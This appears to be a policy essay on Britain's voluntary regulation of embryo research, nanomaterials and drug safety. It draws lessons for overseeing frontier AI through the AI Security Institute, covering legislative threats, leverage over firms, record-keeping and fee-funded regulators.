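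The MRC and the Royal College founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority that March to operate until Parliament passed a law. A centre that wanted to offer IVF or do research applied for a licence and supplied details of any research project, and members of the authority usually visited the centre before deciding, according to AIM25's archive record *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. The authority's total cost in 1985–86 was £82,000, according to Hansard (1986).

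The authority could not legally close a clinic or stop an experiment. Researchers still had a strong reason to cooperate, because they feared a ban rather than a stricter regulator. A scandal at one unlicensed laboratory could have ended all their work. The threat of a ban lasted for years. In 1987 the government proposed a statutory licensing body but offered MPs a choice between allowing research under strict limits and in effect banning it, according to The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*. The voluntary body became the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990.

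The Act's new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took over licensing in August 1991. In its *Chair's letter*, the HFEA told centres that research licensed by the interim body could continue while it considered their applications, but unlicensed research had to stop. A voluntary licence therefore now had legal value for research. Any clinic already offering treatment could continue for the time being, whether or not it had a licence.

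The new regulator inherited much less information about patients. The HFEA had to keep a register of donors, treatments and outcomes from 1 August 1991, but it has no records of treatment before that year, so it cannot tell adults conceived from earlier donations anything about their donors. Some of the voluntary authority's licence applications and inspection reports survive, but in 1999 the Royal College agreed to destroy the unsuccessful applications. Without them, historians will find it difficult to check how strict the authority was.

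Much of the expertise also grew outside government, in the professions, which had learned how to inspect clinics. In January 1990, after nearly five years of voluntary licensing, a minister could not tell the House of Lords how many British laboratories were carrying out IVF. She referred peers to the licensing authority's annual reports, according to Hansard (1990).

### Did the professions write their own rules?

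The main criticism of the voluntary authority is that the professions were regulating themselves. The MRC paid for embryo research, helped run the body that licensed it, and in 1985 assigned a member of staff to help scientists lobby against Powell's bill. Callum Macnaughton, the president of the Royal College, was one of the lobbyists.

The authority also chose contentious wording for its patient consent forms. In July 1990 Lord Kennet complained that they used the word "pre-embryo", which he said the health department, the MRC and the Warnock Committee had all avoided. The government replied that the wording was up to the authority (Hansard, 1990). Patients might be more willing to donate a "pre-embryo" than an embryo. The term was not carried into the 1990 Act, which refers to embryos.

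Most of the Act's main ideas came from the Warnock Committee, which had finished its work before voluntary licensing began. Parliament could therefore compare what the professions were doing with recommendations from a public inquiry. But the inquiry had some ties to the professions, since one member, the embryologist Anne McLaren, argued on the committee for embryo research and later lobbied MPs to protect it.

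The professions probably influenced the law more by keeping research going until MPs voted again. Scientists had told MPs that embryo research could lead to preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), the testing of an IVF embryo for genetic disease before transfer to the womb. Five days before the Commons vote in 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after PGD. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here* (2023) reports a talk in which Peter Braude, one of the scientists who had lobbied MPs, called the case for PGD "overwhelming and hard to vote against".

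Whether this counts as regulatory capture depends on whether allowing the research was against the public interest, which people still disagree about. A poll in April 1985 found that support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when people considered whether it could help eliminate genetic diseases, so the scientists were not simply overriding public opinion. Braude and Martin Johnson, one of the two historians, campaigned for the research, so their accounts may present the scientists more favorably than an opponent's would, though the memos and votes they cite are harder to dispute.

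Britain is now trying voluntary rules again, this time for embryo models, which are made from stem cells and resemble embryos but fall outside the existing rules. The Progress Educational Trust, which grew out of the scientists' campaign in the 1980s, helped publish a voluntary code for them in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code as a first step but thinks voluntary governance alone may not be enough in the longer term.

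### Eleven reports on nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are substances deliberately made from extremely small structures, which can give them unusual properties. In 2006 the British government knew little about their risks or whether existing rules covered them. From September 2006 to September 2008, the environment department, Defra, ran a voluntary scheme that asked companies and researchers to report what they knew about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used.

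By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions and believed that more were on the way (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later it had nine (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total in the seventh quarterly report was eleven, nine from industry and two from academia (CSEP Library 2009).

Many respondents to Defra's consultation had warned that companies would be very unlikely to submit data that could help a competitor if it became public. Defra (2006) summarised 37 responses, 15 of them from companies and trade associations. Defra promised confidentiality, but if someone requested a company's data under freedom of information law, it could promise only to consult the company. The form was long, although companies could leave parts of it blank. Many of the methods for measuring nanomaterials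 did not exist yet or were not standardised, so some companies may have had little to report.

Companies also got very little in return. Defra offered no approval, whereas a drug company that sent data to the Dunlop Committee could get advice that helped it sell a drug, and a clinic that applied to the embryo authority could get a licence. The purpose of Defra's scheme was also unclear to some people, and in May 2008 a Defra report recommended stating the scheme's objectives and data requirements more clearly, according to Technology Law Source (2008).

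Some respondents wanted Defra to make reporting mandatory from the start. Defra replied that it lacked enough evidence to justify this, but promised to act quickly if the evidence changed. However, it had created the scheme because it lacked evidence. Companies that wanted to avoid mandatory reporting could help prevent it by reporting nothing, a problem that Casper and colleagues later described in AI policy. Defra also funded its own research, so it did not rely entirely on companies for evidence.

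The American scheme did better but had similar problems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and 29 companies had responded by its interim report in January 2009, according to *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*. They supplied data on 123 materials. One research firm thought as many as 1,000 companies might be making or using nanomaterials. The EPA considered its scheme a success but admitted it still had gaps in its knowledge of safety. It later required companies to report such information under existing chemicals law, and issued guidance on the rule in 2017.

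France made reporting mandatory in 2012 for anyone who produced, distributed or imported more than 100 grams of nanomaterials a year, according to *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials*. The threshold was low enough to include very small producers. The government did not have to prove a material was dangerous before asking who was making it. Britain did not follow its voluntary scheme with a similar register.

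### Why two schemes led to law

| | Drug safety | Embryo research | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative threat | Ministers announced a review of the law along with the scheme | An inquiry had recommended a law, and many MPs wanted a ban | Ministers promised to act if evidence of a need appeared |
| What the body could withhold | Favourable advice on a new drug | A licence for treatment or research | Nothing |
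| Public records | Annual reports, with drug names and files kept secret | Annual reports, but no national register of patients or donors | Quarterly totals, with companies' data kept confidential |
| Continuity | Same committee members, and many of the same tasks | New regulator, which temporarily accepted existing research licences | No successor scheme |

In drug safety and embryo research, legislation had been officially recommended or promised before the voluntary phase began. The voluntary bodies operated until Parliament acted, so their success does not explain why it did. They did affect how the law worked, most clearly in drug safety, where Parliament made an existing procedure compulsory.

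A promise of legislation is not enough by itself, as Labour's missing AI bill shows. In the 1960s and 1980s, ministers also had a public reason to follow through. Thalidomide had injured children, and many MPs would have banned embryo research if the government had left it to scientists. Nanomaterials had caused no comparable disaster or moral argument, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the design of the schemes.

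Companies and clinics cooperated when the voluntary body had something they wanted. The Dunlop Committee could withhold its approval without a statutory power because the industry had agreed to respect its advice. AISI also has no legal power to stop a release, but developers have not promised to follow its advice. It can offer them useful tests, which they are free to decline.

Good public records do not seem to have been necessary for legislation, since Parliament put the drug system in statute even though much of the system's work was secret. Poor records caused problems later, when outsiders could not check the drug committee's decisions and the fertility regulator could not recover records that nobody had required clinics to send it. Defra ended its scheme with very little information to preserve.

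There is less evidence about staff. Keeping the same committee must have helped the drug regulator start work in 1971, but the HFEA was a new organisation and still took over licensing. Keeping the same people was therefore useful but perhaps not essential, provided that the new regulator could continue an existing procedure.

### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than the law did in any of these cases. The drug committee worked under a voluntary agreement for about eight years, and six years passed between the Warnock report and the Act. At the rate AISI has measured, the hacking tasks AI can complete would become about 28 times longer in two years, which is how long Defra's scheme lasted. A test that officials devised at the start of a scheme that long might be useless by the end. A duty to report what exists, like France's, would probably stay useful longer than a rule based on a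 particular test score.

AI is easier to supervise than nanomaterials in some ways because fewer companies are involved. Nanomaterials producers were numerous and included small firms that might struggle with paperwork. A few large companies develop most frontier AI models, and they are known to officials and can handle the paperwork. But a voluntary scheme for AI also depends more on each company. If a leading developer refuses to take part, officials may learn little about a large part of frontier development, whereas Defra could have learned a lot even if any particular nanomaterials company had refused.

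Expertise is also much more expensive now. The embryo authority's £82,000 budget would be worth a few hundred thousand pounds today, while AISI started with £100 million to cover the period until 2030. Dunlop's experts mostly judged data that companies had already produced, but AISI designs and runs its own tests.

Even so, the drug regulator eventually struggled to recruit and keep experts, as AI institutes do. By 1987 it had about 300 staff, but civil service pay was too low to attract enough experienced pharmacists and doctors, and those it trained often left for drug companies. Companies were already covering about 62% of its £9.2 million running costs, mostly through licence fees. The official review recommended that companies cover the full amount, and the industry's trade association said its members would accept higher fees if the money paid for more experienced staff, who could make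 decisions faster.

AI developers might accept a similar bargain, since a long wait for a test could delay a valuable product. But a regulator that depends on fees has a reason to keep the companies happy. The 1987 review proposed giving the industry seats on the committee that would set the regulator's budget. A government that charges AI developers for testing should not give them such seats, and it should set the fees in law so that a company cannot reduce the regulator's income because it dislikes a result.
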